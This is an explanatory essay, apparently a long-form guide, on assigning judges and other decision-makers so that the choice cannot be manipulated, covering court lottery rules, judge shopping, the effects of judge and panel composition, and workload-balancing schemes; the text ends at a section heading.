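# Assigning judges, reviewers and auditors by algorithm so that the choice cannot be manipulated

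## What an assignment system does and where it can be manipulated

An assignment system is the set of rules, people and software an institution uses to choose who will decide a case. Courts match lawsuits with judges, scientific conferences match submitted papers with reviewers, regulators match factories with auditors, and AI evaluation schemes match AI models with the people or other models that test them. The lawsuit, paper, factory or model is the case, and the judge, reviewer, auditor or evaluator assigned to it is the decision-maker.

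Decision-makers differ, so the choice of who decides can change the result, and people try to control that choice. In judge shopping, parties try to get a particular judge, usually through where, when or how often they file. In steering, people inside the institution send a case to a particular decision-maker. The usual American answer to both is a lottery. Macfarlane (2024) explains that random assignment keeps a judge from pulling a specific case onto their docket and a party from choosing who will preside. But a lottery is only one part of an assignment system, because somebody has to write the list of names before the draw and somebody can usually undo the result afterwards.

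### One lawsuit, five steps

Suppose a company in Santa Ana, California, sues a competitor in Los Angeles for copying its trademark. Both cities are in the federal Central District of California, where the U.S. District Court's *General Order No. 26-11* (2026) sets out how to assign the case to a judge.

The court begins by forming the pool, the list of decision-makers eligible for the case at the moment of assignment. The court has three divisions (Western, Southern and Eastern) and calls each list a "deck". Because the plaintiff is based in Santa Ana, the case goes to the Southern Division's deck, which holds the active judges who sit there and any senior, semi-retired judges who opt in. A party can influence this step without breaking a rule. The Southern Division takes a suit between private parties if at least half of the plaintiffs who reside in the district, or half of the defendants,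 reside in that division. A dispute between two Los Angeles companies would go to the Western Division, but if the plaintiff finds a co-plaintiff in Santa Ana with its own claim, half of the plaintiffs reside in the Southern Division and the case goes to that division's deck. The chief judge can also change the pool by removing an unavailable judge from a deck after consulting a committee of colleagues.

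Next, a published assignment rule turns the pool, the workloads and the exceptions into each person's probability of getting the case. In this court it works like a pack of cards. Each active judge starts with 25 cards in the division's civil deck, and each new case uses one up. When a division's deck runs out, its cases use another division's deck, and when all three decks are empty the court refills them together. If every remaining card is equally likely to be drawn, a judge's probability is the number of cards that judge has left, divided by the number left in the deck. With four judges and a full deck, each has a 25% chance. Late in the cycle, if five cards are left and three belong to one judge, that judge has a 60% chance. The judges who write the rule and the staff who count the cards could manipulate this step. The clerk adds and removes cards to compensate for transfers and recusals,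 and a false entry would change everyone's chances even if the draw itself was run correctly.

The draw is the random step that selects a decision-maker according to those probabilities. A module in the court's electronic filing system makes the draw, so whoever writes or runs that software might bias the random numbers or learn them early. A party can try to get more draws. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) describes how litigants used to file several complaints about the same dispute, then drop the ones that reached unsympathetic judges. If *n* judges have equal chances and a party makes *k* filings, the probability that at least one filing reaches the favoured judge is 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*k*. For ten judges, that is 10% with one filing and 41% with five. The Central District has a rule that defends against this. When someone identifies a new civil suit as identical to an earlier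 one, even a closed one, the clerk prepares an order to send it to the judge who had the earlier suit.

An override is any human act that replaces, repeats or bypasses the draw, including a later reassignment. More than a third of the Central District's order deals with reassignment. A judge with a conflict of interest steps aside and the case returns to the deck. A party can ask for a judge's disqualification, though the request goes first to that judge. Two judges can move a case between them by signing a joint order. If the trademark plaintiff files a notice that its suit is related to an older one, the judge who has the older suit may take the new one as well. These provisions all have sensible reasons, but each gives somebody a choice. With related cases, for example, the party chooses which older case to cite and the judge chooses whether to accept the new one.

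The crudest override, which no rulebook provides for, is for an official to run the draw out of public view and, if they dislike the result, run it again as if the first draw had never happened. Stern, Simplicio and colleagues call this rerandomization in *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020). As with repeated filings, each extra try raises the chance of getting a preferred result, but repeated filings leave complaints on record at the courthouse, while a secret redraw may leave no evidence.

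This is why the last step, the record, matters. The Central District keeps an assignment history for each deck and adds the judge's initials to every case number. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *General Order No. 44* requires a record of all assignments and reassignments. A list of results would not expose a secret redraw. To find one, an inspector would need the pool as it stood at that moment, each judge's probability, the random value and a log of every run, along with any override and the name of the person who ordered it. In both courts the clerk's office administers the assignments and keeps the records, so the staff best placed to steer a case are also best placed to leave something out of the record.

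### Uniform, unpredictable, checkable

People who call a draw "random" may mean any of three properties, and a draw can have any one of them without the other two. A draw is uniform if everyone in the pool has the same chance or, where the rule deliberately sets unequal chances, the chance the rule prescribes. It is unpredictable if nobody with an interest in the result can work it out beforehand. It is checkable if an outsider can confirm afterwards that the institution followed the rule.

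Suppose a clerk, alone in an office, fairly shuffles a list of ten judges, pins it to the wall and works down it. The draw is uniform because every judge had the same chance of every place. But any lawyer who has seen the list can predict who comes next, and nobody can check the shuffle because only the clerk saw it. A draw can also be unpredictable without being uniform or checkable. Samaha discusses an observer who knows that a die is loaded but not which way. The die favours some faces, but the observer has no reason to expect one over another. If someone throws it behind a curtain, nobody can check the throw either.

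Germany assigns judges without a lottery, and its system comes close to being only checkable. Article 101 of its constitution guarantees everyone their "lawful judge", which means that general rules set in advance must fix who judges a case, so that nobody can pick a judge for a particular dispute or person. In *Case Allocation and the Rule of Law*, Butler (2002) describes how a committee of judges at each court writes an allocation plan for the year ahead. The 2002 plan for the regional court in Braunschweig ran to 24 pages and divided 55 judges among 12 civil and 11 criminal chambers. Some kinds of civil dispute went to particular chambers and the rest went to the next free chamber under a points system, while each criminal chamber had its own geographical district. The plan also settled who stood in during holidays and illness. It is available through the court's registry, so an outsider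 can compare it with what the court did. However, a litigant can often use it to predict the chamber, and a plaintiff who is in no hurry might delay filing until a better chamber is next.

German law guards against this by being strict about the assignment rules rather than by assigning judges at random. The Constitutional Court has held that the mere possibility of manipulation breaches Article 101. Some academics and practitioners reject this standard because they would require proof that someone had used the opportunity. The court has also examined decisions outside the assignment plan, such as setting a trial date, which can amount to choosing a judge. In one case, a judge from outside the responsible chamber had set the date, and two of the chamber's own members were on holiday or otherwise unavailable that day. The court found merit in the defendant's complaint.

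Real lotteries tend to have some of the three properties and lack others. During the Vietnam War, American officials drew birthdays from a transparent urn, in public, to decide whom the army would call up. Stern and colleagues recount that later analysis nevertheless found a significant bias towards dates late in the year, whose balls had gone into the urn last. Analysts found no bias in the results of software for choosing American jurors, but the authorities never published the code, and people distrusted it. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, criticised Brazil's Supreme Court for assigning cases with an algorithm whose code neither the public nor the litigants could inspect.

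Unpredictability is the hardest of the three properties to assess because it depends on what the observer knows. The Central District's card system gives every judge an equal share of cases over a full cycle, but the judges' initials on the case numbers are public. A lawyer who tracked them could in principle work out whose name was on the last card, although transfers and credits would make the count less reliable. An operator who knows the starting value of the court's random number generator may know the next judge even when lawyers can only guess. A draw can therefore prevent judge shopping by lawyers without preventing steering by insiders. Some cryptographic protocols aim to provide all three properties at once, against both insiders and outsiders.

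### Why institutions draw lots, and what it costs them

Institutions assign decision-makers at random so that people with an interest in the result cannot influence who decides it. Stern and colleagues compare this with a clinical trial. If patients could choose their own treatment, the wealthier and better informed would choose better, but they would also be more likely to recover anyway, so nobody could tell what effect the drug had. Judges have opinions and a history of past decisions, so if litigants could influence which judge they got, the richer and better connected would more often get a sympathetic one. Random assignment prevents both problems because money and connections do not affect it.

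By the fourth century BCE, the Athenians were assigning jurors to courts by lot to prevent manipulation. About 6,000 citizens served as potential jurors, and an ordinary court had 501 of them. Marcondes and colleagues remark that the ancient sources say very little about why people drew lots, but Aristotle gives reasons at several points in his account of the courts in *The Athenian Constitution*. On a court day, jurors arrived by tribe through ten separate entrances and dropped boxwood tickets bearing their names into chests. An attendant shook the chests, and a magistrate drew one ticket from each. The men whose tickets were drawn hung the others on a rack; they too were chosen by lot, in case a permanent ticket-hanger tampered with the results. Black and white dice then decided which ticket-holders would serve. Each chosen juror drew a lettered counter that assigned him to a court and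 took a staff in that court's colour, so that anyone who entered the wrong courtroom would be noticed. Another draw assigned the presiding magistrates to courts. Aristotle says the aim was to make it "impossible for any one to collect the jurors of his choice" in one court, since a would-be briber could not know that morning whom to bribe.

Athens also had trouble with its candidate pools. Local districts once chose some magistrates by lot from among their own residents, but they began selling the posts, so the Athenians moved most of these draws to the level of the whole tribe.

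Modern courts give much the same reasons. On U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, Judge Robert J. Conrad Jr., secretary of the judiciary's policy-making body, explained that random assignment deters judge shopping and keeps courts from assigning cases according to a judge's perceived merits or abilities. Samaha is more sceptical that lotteries are special, because many flat rules, such as "oldest people win", constrain officials just as well. On Samaha's account, a lottery differs by combining a flat rule with equal chances and a good deal of uncertainty. That combination matters for assignment because a litigant can exploit a flat rule if its outcome is foreseeable.

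The most obvious drawback of a lottery is that it ignores what each judge is good at. As Samaha points out, law firms do not normally hand out paid work at random. The German approach makes more use of expertise, because a plan may send every medical negligence case to the same judge, provided it does so as a general rule. A lottery can also give two halves of one dispute to different judges, who then both have to learn the facts. To avoid this, the Central District sends a challenge to one of its own criminal convictions back to the judge who entered the judgment. A case can also be delayed there if the lottery assigns it to a judge with a full calendar, and two-thirds of the other judges must agree to move it for that reason.

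Independent draws can also leave workloads uneven. If each of 100 cases is assigned by an independent and equal draw among four judges, each judge gets 25 cases on average, but the standard deviation is √(100 × ¼ × ¾), or about 4.3, so it would not be unusual for one judge to get 20 and another 30. The 25-card deck removes that spread but makes the later draws easier to guess. Most repairs to a lottery involve a similar tradeoff, restoring some expertise, continuity, speed or balance but giving somebody a little more knowledge of the outcome or a little more influence over it.

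### What a manipulator gains

How much a given weakness matters depends on two quantities. One is how far the manipulation raises the chance of getting a favoured decision-maker. The other is how much that person changes the chance of winning. Let *p* be the chance of drawing the favoured judge honestly and *q* the chance after manipulation. Let *f* be the party's chance of winning before that judge, and *o* its average chance before the others. The honest chance of winning is *pf* + (1 − *p*)*o*. Replace *p* with *q*, subtract, and what remains is

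gain = (*q* − *p*) × (*f* − *o*).

This assumes that the manipulation doesn't change the other judges' chances of being assigned relative to one another. The formula also covers a party that wants to avoid a hostile judge. Both factors are then negative, so the gain is still positive.

As an invented example, suppose a court has ten judges, and a plaintiff wins 60% of the time before one favoured judge and 45% of the time before the others. One secret redraw raises the chance of getting the favoured judge from 10% to 19%, which raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by 0.09 × 0.15, or a little over one percentage point. Filing the same suit five times raises the chance of getting that judge to 41% and the chance of winning by between four and five points. If the plaintiff can file in a courthouse where the favoured judge sits alone, the chance of getting that judge rises from 10% to 100%,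 and the chance of winning rises by 13.5 points. On a claim worth ten million dollars, that is an expected gain of $1.35 million. On these figures, lawfully choosing where to file is worth about ten times as much as the fraudulent redraw.

The measure counts only wins and losses. Litigants may also favour a judge because they expect an earlier trial date, a larger award or a better bargaining position in settlement talks, and some will care more about these than about the verdict.

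If *f* equals *o*, the gain is zero no matter how badly the draw has gone wrong. Samaha likewise notes that assignment would not affect outcomes if all decision-makers were exactly alike. They do differ, and honest lotteries produce data that can show by how much. When chance alone decides which judge gets which case, a lasting difference between two judges' results is hard to attribute to differences between the cases.

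## How much the choice of judge or panel changes the outcome

In the early 2000s, a Colombian who sought asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found this gap in 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. To win, an applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution at home. The judge decides whether the applicant's story would qualify and whether it is true, and the judge's temperament can greatly affect the second decision.

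Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain the gap, because administrators in each court assigned new cases to even out workloads, without regard to the merits. Chance could also create a gap, but its effect shrinks as the number of cases grows. If a judge's long-run grant rate is 40%, the rate over 100 cases has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about five percentage points. Among two dozen such judges, one or two might appear ten points stricter or more lenient than they are, but chance would not produce a rate of 5% or 88%.

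Comparisons between courts are less reliable because different courts may have attracted different applicants. Chinese applicants won 7% of the time in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues knew of no reason why Orlando should get so many more genuine claims, but their best evidence comes from comparing judges in the same court who heard applicants from the same country.

The gaps also vary with the kind of case. In one regional office, individual asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach a court, had grant rates for Indian claims ranging from 3% to 88%. In another office, no officer's grant rate for Ethiopians was more than 50% above or below the office average of 72%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suspect that training and supervision make some offices more consistent.

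Average grant rates can hide disagreement too. If judges with rates of 5% and 88% heard the same cases, they would disagree about at least 83% of them. Two judges who each grant 40% might agree about every case or disagree about as many as 80%. A lawyer who knows which arguments each judge likes could therefore gain from choosing between two judges with identical grant rates.

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research centre at Syracuse University, later analysed individual court records and reported in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* that the differences between judges had grown. TRAC identified pressure to decide cases faster as a possible cause, but did not find a definitive link.

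A clerk who moved a Colombian's asylum case from the judge with a 5% grant rate to the judge with an 88% grant rate would have raised the applicant's chances by 83 percentage points. Few manipulators could gain that much. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues contrast asylum with federal criminal sentencing in 1986–87, where judges differed by about 17%, or five months, and people thought even that was large enough to justify national guidelines.

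### One seat out of three

Appeal courts usually decide in panels, so someone who controls one seat still needs another vote. Suppose that 40% of the judges in a large pool favour a party and vote that way, and that two votes on a panel of three decide the case. A random panel has three favourable judges 6.4% of the time (0.4³) and exactly two 28.8% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6), so the party wins 35.2% of the time. If the party can choose one member, it needs only one of the other two to be favourable, and its chance of winning rises to 64% (1 − 0.6²). If it can choose two members, it always wins.

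| Share of the pool that is favourable | Random panel | One member chosen | Two members chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 36% | 100% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 64% | 100% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 84% | 100% |

When a share *p* of the pool is favourable, choosing one favourable member of a three-member panel adds 2*p*(1 − *p*)² to the chance of a favourable majority. The gain is largest, at just under 30 percentage points, when a third of the pool is favourable. In a small court the figures are a little lower because the same judge cannot be drawn twice. With ten judges, four of them favourable, a random panel has a favourable majority 33.3% of the time, and choosing one favourable member raises that to 58.3%.

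Real judges are less predictable than this. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) give an example in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* in which Republican appointees would uphold a government programme 40% of the time and Democratic appointees 70% of the time. If the judges vote independently, a panel of three Republican appointees upholds it 35% of the time. The figure rises to 50% with one Democratic appointee, 66% with two and 78% with three. Each replacement raises the chance by 13 to 16 points, about half the effect of choosing a seat when every vote is certain.

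### How colleagues change a judge's vote

Judges on a panel do not vote independently. Sunstein and colleagues collected 4,958 published decisions by three-judge panels of the federal appeals courts, most of them on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and disability. They classed each judge by the party of the appointing president and each vote as liberal or conservative. Panels of three Republican appointees reached the liberal result 34% of the time, compared with 39% for panels with one Democratic appointee, 50% for those with two and 61% for those with three.

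Sunstein and colleagues tested whether majority voting alone could explain the spread, using the subjects in which panels differed. In those subjects, Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. If judges voted independently at those rates, all-Democratic panels would reach liberal outcomes 23 percentage points more often than all-Republican ones, but the actual difference was 35 points. The researchers acknowledge that the test isn't clean, because judges on these courts never vote alone and nobody can observe how they would vote without colleagues.

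The individual votes are more direct evidence. In the subjects where the parties differed, judges voted as follows:

| Judge's two colleagues | Liberal votes by Republican appointees | Liberal votes by Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Two Republican appointees | 30% | 45% |
| One of each | 35% | 51% |
| Two Democratic appointees | 44% | 63% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted almost exactly like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican ones. This is a panel effect, a change in one member's vote caused by who else is on the panel. Across all the subjects, a judge's own party made a difference of 13 points, and the party of both colleagues together made a difference of 14, or about seven points each. Manipulating the assignment to replace a Republican appointee with a Democratic one therefore changes that seat's vote by 13 points on average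 and each of the other two votes by about seven. Roughly half of the total effect comes from the two judges who were not replaced.

Revesz (1997), in *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, had already found a panel effect in the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to environmental rules. Republican appointees voted for industry's challenges nearly twice as often as Democratic appointees did. The gaps were smaller when environmental groups brought the challenge, and in two of the six periods the rates were only 44% and 42%. Revesz concluded that the ideology of the other judges on the panel predicted a judge's vote better than the judge's own. Sunstein and colleagues studied a wider range of cases and found that the two predicted votes about equally well.

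Harry Edwards, then chief judge of the Washington court, called Revesz's interpretations "bogus" and argued that law and collegiality decide cases, not personal politics. But collegial discussion is a leading explanation of panel effects, so they seem to disagree partly about what to call the influence rather than whether it exists.

### Sex and race

Besides party, researchers have tested the effect of a judge's sex. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) asked whether men vote differently when a woman sits with them, using data from Sunstein's group covering 13 areas of law. They doubted that appeals courts assign judges truly at random, so they gave each man's vote a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that he would be sitting with a woman, given his ideology, age, court and other traits. They then matched votes from mixed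 panels with votes from all-male panels that had nearly the same score.

A judge's sex had no consistent effect in 12 of the 13 areas of law studied. The exception was sex discrimination in employment, where women were about ten percentage points more likely than comparable men to vote for the person alleging discrimination, and men were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so when a woman was on the panel. Simpler comparisons had also suggested effects in disability and death penalty cases, but these disappeared after matching.

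Race seems to matter more in the cases where researchers have looked for its effect. Kastellec's *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (2013) also used matching and found that black judges were significantly more likely than others to support affirmative action programmes. Hotchkiss (2013), summarising the research for Princeton University, wrote that adding one black judge to an otherwise nonblack panel "nearly ensures" a vote for the programme. Kastellec's *The Impact of Judicial Diversity on the Court of Appeals* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014) explains that influence on colleagues matters so much because only about 10% of appeals judges are black. At that share, under 3% of random panels would have a black majority, but 27% would have at least one black member.

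In a later study of death penalty appeals, Kastellec (2020) found that adding a black judge to an otherwise nonblack panel substantially raised the chance of relief, but only when the defendant was black. Averaging over all death penalty cases would have diluted that effect, so a study that finds "no panel effect" in a whole area of law may miss a large effect in some of its cases.

The makeup of a panel also seems to matter outside disputes about race or sex. Burbank and Farhang studied appeals over whether a lawsuit may go ahead as a class action, on behalf of many people. In decisions that set precedent, all-Democratic panels allowed class actions at more than twice the rate of all-Republican ones. Panels with one African American member or two women were also more favourable to class actions, but panels with only one woman were not.

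Some of these findings rest on the same data, so the articles are not all independent evidence. Boyd and colleagues reused the data from Sunstein's group, and Kastellec's affirmative action study started from 162 of its cases, which Kastellec rechecked and extended. In *Trading Diversity?*, Copus, Hübert and Pellaton criticise earlier research on judges' race and sex for relying on few cases and few judges and for using designs that limit causal conclusions. Their data cover every civil rights case filed in 20 federal trial courts over several decades.

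### Why one colleague can matter so much

Two judges can outvote a third, but the third can still influence them. One explanation is deliberation, since the third judge may know something the others don't or make an argument they had not considered. For sex discrimination cases, Boyd and colleagues favour a version of this explanation in which men treat a female colleague's professional experience as useful information. This fits their finding that the effect appeared only in those cases. But men might also give way in those cases to avoid conflict, and the data include too few panels with two women and one man to test for that.

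Another explanation is that judges avoid dissent. An outnumbered judge who dissents has to write an opinion that won't change the result and may irritate two colleagues the judge will work with for years. Signing the majority's opinion can be easier, perhaps in return for making it more moderate. Sunstein and colleagues call this the "collegial concurrence". Reluctance to dissent most easily explains why the outnumbered judge moves towards the majority, but a majority that values unanimity may move as well. In work on gender and race in the federal appeals courts, Wawro attributes the influence of outnumbered women to the norm of unanimity.

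Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, propose a third explanation, the threat of exposure. If the majority is about to ignore a precedent, a colleague from the other party has a reason to point this out. They tested this on decisions of the Washington appeals court from 1991 to 1995 that cited *Chevron*, a Supreme Court precedent that at the time required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. They inferred from the challenger's identity whether the agency's policy was liberal or conservative, then checked whether the panel accepted the agency's reading.

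When the precedent favoured a policy that the panel's majority would probably dislike, panels from a single party followed it in 7 of 21 cases (33%), while panels with one member from the other party followed it in 47 of 76 (62%). When the precedent suited the majority, the rates were 71% for single-party panels and 84% for mixed panels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Majorities apparently gave way to a lone colleague more often when the precedent supported that colleague's position.

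The samples are small. If four more of those 21 one-party cases had gone the other way, the 33% would have been 52%. *Chevron* allowed judges to reject an agency's reading when the law was clear, so judges who refused to defer weren't necessarily disobeying it.

It is also unclear what the majority fears from exposure. Reversal by the Supreme Court is an unlikely answer because that court reviews few cases. It also had a Republican majority at the time, yet Republican panels often accepted liberal agency policies. Congress can overturn a court's reading of a law too, but Revesz's follow-up study, *Congressional Influence on Judicial Behavior*, found no significant sign that control of Congress or the presidency affected the court's ideological divisions. The study covered challenges to the health and safety decisions of 20 agencies between 1970 and 1996. Cross and Tiller think the pressure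 comes mostly from inside the panel, where a colleague makes the other two notice that they have been rationalising, so their theory is close to one based on deliberation.

In *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, Linkous and Tiller defend whistleblowing theory against Kim, who attributes panel effects to strategic alignment. They argue that Kim neglects the role of legal doctrine in both strategy and deliberation.

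*Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns* (Fischman, 2015) offers a simpler interpretation of all these results. Researchers usually study how a colleague's party, sex or race affects a judge, but Fischman studied the effect of the colleague's vote. After reanalysing 11 earlier studies and adding three new data sets, Fischman found that the influence of colleagues' votes was "strikingly uniform" across almost every type of case. On this interpretation, panel effects seem to vary because party, sex and race matter to how judges vote in some cases but not in others. Where men and women vote alike, adding a woman to the panel changes nothing, even though the judges' votes still influence one another.

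In a rough model, each colleague's liberal vote raises a judge's chance of voting liberal by β. Solving for all three votes together, since each judge influences the other two, shows that replacing both colleagues has 2β/(1 − β) times the effect of replacing the judge. Sunstein et al.'s averages of 14 and 13 points imply that β is about 0.35, so each colleague who votes liberal makes a judge about 35 points more likely to do the same. The model assumes that influence is linear and equally strong for everyone. The sex discrimination results fit the model poorly, because a woman's presence changed men's votes by more than the difference between men's and women's own votes. That may be noise, or women may have had extra influence in those cases.

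The balance between these explanations may also have changed since the main data sets ended in the early 2000s. Larsen and Devins (2026) consider whether federal appeals judges now write separate opinions to show commitment to a "partisan team". If they do, dissenting has benefits as well as drawbacks for a judge, and an outnumbered judge may be less willing to compromise now than in the older data.

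### Small effects and a crude label

Sunstein and colleagues deliberately chose subjects in which they expected politics to matter, and the effect of panel composition still varied widely.

| Subject | Cases | Liberal result, all-Republican panels | Liberal result, all-Democratic panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 155 | 37% | 85% |
| Sex discrimination | 1,007 | 31% | 75% |
| Abortion | 101 | 53% | 78% |
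| Death penalty | 181 | 18% | 33% |
| Criminal appeals | 1,176 | 31% | 34% |

In criminal appeals, and in cases where owners claimed that the government had taken their property, neither the judge's party nor that of the other judges on the panel made a significant difference. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that precedent may settle most of these disputes or that appointees of both parties may agree. Many criminal appeals are also weak, because defendants who don't pay for an appeal have little reason not to file one.

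In abortion cases, judges' votes varied with their own party but not with their colleagues', presumably because their convictions were too strong for colleagues to sway. Democratic appointees voted for abortion rights 70% of the time. Three judges voting independently at that rate would produce a majority for abortion rights 78% of the time, which matches the actual rate for all-Democratic panels. Someone who controls who fills one seat in such a case still gains a vote, but doesn't influence how the other two judges vote.

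All these figures come from published decisions. Courts usually leave easy cases unpublished, and Sunstein and colleagues expect that including them would shrink both the party and panel effects. A manipulator would therefore gain less from choosing the panel in an average appeal than the table suggests.

The party of the appointing president is also a crude guide to how an individual judge will vote. Across the sample, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%, so about half of the Democratic appointees' votes were conservative. Fischman and Law's *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* quotes Edwards's complaint that researchers portray judges as "knee-jerk ideologues", and figures like these don't support that portrayal. Boyd and colleagues prefer a continuous score of each judge's ideology, but their overall results stayed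 the same when they used party instead. Party is good enough for comparing large groups, but it cannot distinguish two appointees of the same president. A litigant who has read both judges' past decisions may know which one is more likely to favor them.

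## Writing the assignment rule: pools, workloads and exceptions

A court that assigns cases at random must still decide which judges may receive a case, what share each should take, and what to do when the judge drawn is ill, has a conflict of interest or is already hearing a similar dispute. Each decision affects the judges' chances of being assigned a case, so each could give a party or an official a way to influence the result.

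The basic formula is simple. Every judge in the pool has a weight, and a judge's probability of getting the case is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights in the pool:

*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

In a court with eight full-time judges of weight 1 and two half-time judges of weight 0.5, the weights add up to 9, so each full-time judge has an 11.1% chance of being assigned a given case and each half-time judge has a 5.6% chance. Some courts already publish figures that could serve as weights. The 2024 plan of Landgericht Landau (2024), a German regional court, lists fractions for the three judges of one civil chamber, with 0.10 for the court's president, 0.50 for the deputy presiding judge and 0.10 for the third member. Landau does not draw lots, but a lottery with those weights would give the deputy a five-in-seven chance of being assigned each case.

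### Who is in the pool

When one judge leaves the pool, each remaining judge's chance of being assigned a case rises. In June 2023, federal prosecutors in the Southern District of Florida charged Donald Trump with illegally keeping classified documents. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon, who had ruled for Trump in an earlier suit over papers that the FBI had seized from his home. Macfarlane (2024), in *Constitutional Case Assignment*, reports the court clerk's explanation that the timing had made Cannon more likely to be chosen. At least one senior judge had filled a yearly quota of cases, and two others had probably filled theirs. If three judges leave a pool of six with equal weights, the chance of each remaining judge doubles from 17% to 33%. Macfarlane points out that quotas cannot explain why another suit against Trump, filed in January 2023, had also gone to Cannon. People outside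 the court cannot calculate how unlikely this sequence of assignments was without knowing the judges' weights on each date.

A party that knows about a quota also has a reason to wait until an unwelcome judge has filled it. A court can avoid this by spreading the reduction over the year. For example, a senior judge who wants half a normal load could have half weight all year, rather than full weight until June and none afterwards. The workload is about the same either way.

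Judges also influence the pool. At the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, the *Rules for the Division of Business Among District Judges* (2021) require senior judges to tell a committee how many new cases they will take and of what kinds. The Central District of California instead lets a senior judge return a new criminal case within 10 days and a new civil case within 30. A judge can use this rule to avoid a case, though not to obtain one. The New York method is harder to abuse because judges choose before they know who the parties are.

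Specialists may need their own pool. *The Danger of Nonrandom Case Assignment* (Macfarlane, 2014) describes a programme that let New York judges decline patent cases they drew. The court then redrew each declined case among ten judges who had volunteered for patent work. If all 30 non-volunteers in a court of 40 judges declined, each volunteer's chance of getting a given patent case would rise from 2.5% to 10%. The volunteers would gain experience, and patent lawyers would have fewer judges to study.

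Geography can shrink the pool further, in some places to a single judge. *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness* (Shanor, 2023) points to two large federal districts, the Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri, that draw from all their judges wherever in the district a party files. The Central District of California does this for suits that seek to block or enforce a law across the whole state or country. Under its order, if a plaintiff adds such a demand after filing, the case goes back for a district-wide draw unless the judge has already set a schedule.

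### Hard cases and easy ones

Two judges with 50 cases each may have very different amounts of work. One solution is to score cases by difficulty. Kern (2025), in *Lawful Judge and Efficiency in Case Assignment*, gives the scale that the appeals court in Karlsruhe uses to distribute cases among its panels:

| Type of appeal | Points |
|---|---|
| Against a court order | 20 |
| Against an order in a commercial court case | 40 |
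| Against an ordinary judgment | 60 |
| Against a medical malpractice judgment | 90 |
| In an intellectual property case | 120 |

The assignment rule counts one intellectual property appeal as much as six appeals against orders when measuring a panel's workload.

California's Central District instead uses separate decks for ordinary and complex criminal cases. A case is "complex" if it has at least eight defendants or if the prosecution's evidence will take more than twelve trial days. A prosecutor with eight suspects could therefore charge seven, get a judge from the ordinary deck and add the eighth later. The court's order then corrects the judge's card count but leaves the case with that judge. This is worth trying only if the prosecutor knows that the preferred judge has a larger share of the remaining cards in one deck than in the other.

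Finer measures of difficulty are fairer to judges but easier for parties to influence. *Minimum Judicial Standards IV* (2014), by the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary (an association of bodies that oversee courts), lists possible measures, including the numbers of parties, witnesses and experts, the value of the dispute and the number of pages in the file. A lawyer can easily add pages, but would find it harder to turn a medical malpractice claim into another type of case.

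### Balancing workloads without revealing the next judge

Suppose a court assigns cases to ten judges with equal weights by dealing cards without replacement from a deck that holds one card for each judge, and reshuffles when the deck is empty. Each judge gets exactly one case in every ten. But anyone who has seen the first nine assignments from a deck knows who will get the tenth case, and someone who has seen eight has a 50% chance of guessing the ninth. Over the whole cycle, an observer who always names a judge whose card is still in the deck will be right 29% of the time, compared with 10% for someone guessing blindly.

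Independent draws remove this advantage because each judge has a 10% chance every time, whatever has happened before. But the workloads become uneven. Over 100 cases each judge receives 10 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so it would be normal for one judge to get 6 and another 14. The standard deviation grows to 9.5 after 1,000 cases.

A larger deck is a common compromise. With 25 cards for each of ten judges, 125 cards remain halfway through the cycle. The judge with the most cards left will typically have about 16 of them, so an observer who has counted every card can predict the next judge only about 13% of the time. The last few cards are still easy to guess, so the court can reshuffle before the deck runs out. If it reshuffles the ten-card deck after every five cards, an observer never has more than a one-in-six chance of guessing the next judge.

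Another compromise is to let the probabilities adjust slowly to each judge's load. For example, a judge's chance of getting the next case could start at 10%, rise by one percentage point for each case the judge is behind the average, and fall by one point for each case ahead. Under this rule, the standard deviation of a judge's caseload around the average levels off at about 2.1 cases.

| Method, with ten judges | Success rate of the best guess | Standard deviation after 100 cases |
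|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 10% | 3.0 |
| Probabilities that adjust by one point per case | about 12% | about 2.0 |
| Ten-card deck, reshuffled after five | 13% | 2.2 |
| Ten-card deck, dealt to the end | 29% | 0 |

The two middle methods remove a quarter to a third of the imbalance and reveal very little about the next assignment. A court that needs nearly equal caseloads every month might still prefer a deck. But a court that can tolerate a difference of a few cases has little reason to deal every card before reshuffling.

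Slow adjustment causes trouble when a judge has been away. A judge who returns 20 cases behind would have a 30% chance of getting each new one, and lawyers could predict this. The court can prevent it by setting the returning judge's count to the average. A newly appointed judge raises the same problem. New York's Southern District gives new judges an equal share of pending cases, drawn by lot, but only from cases their colleagues have marked as eligible for transfer, so those colleagues can choose what to give away.

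Brazil's Supreme Court says that it adjusts for workload. Each justice occupies a numbered chair, and a chair that has received a large share of past cases is less likely to receive the next one. The formula is part of the secret algorithm that Marcondes and colleagues criticised, so insiders who know it, but not litigants, can calculate the odds for each case.

### Recusal, replacement and urgent cases

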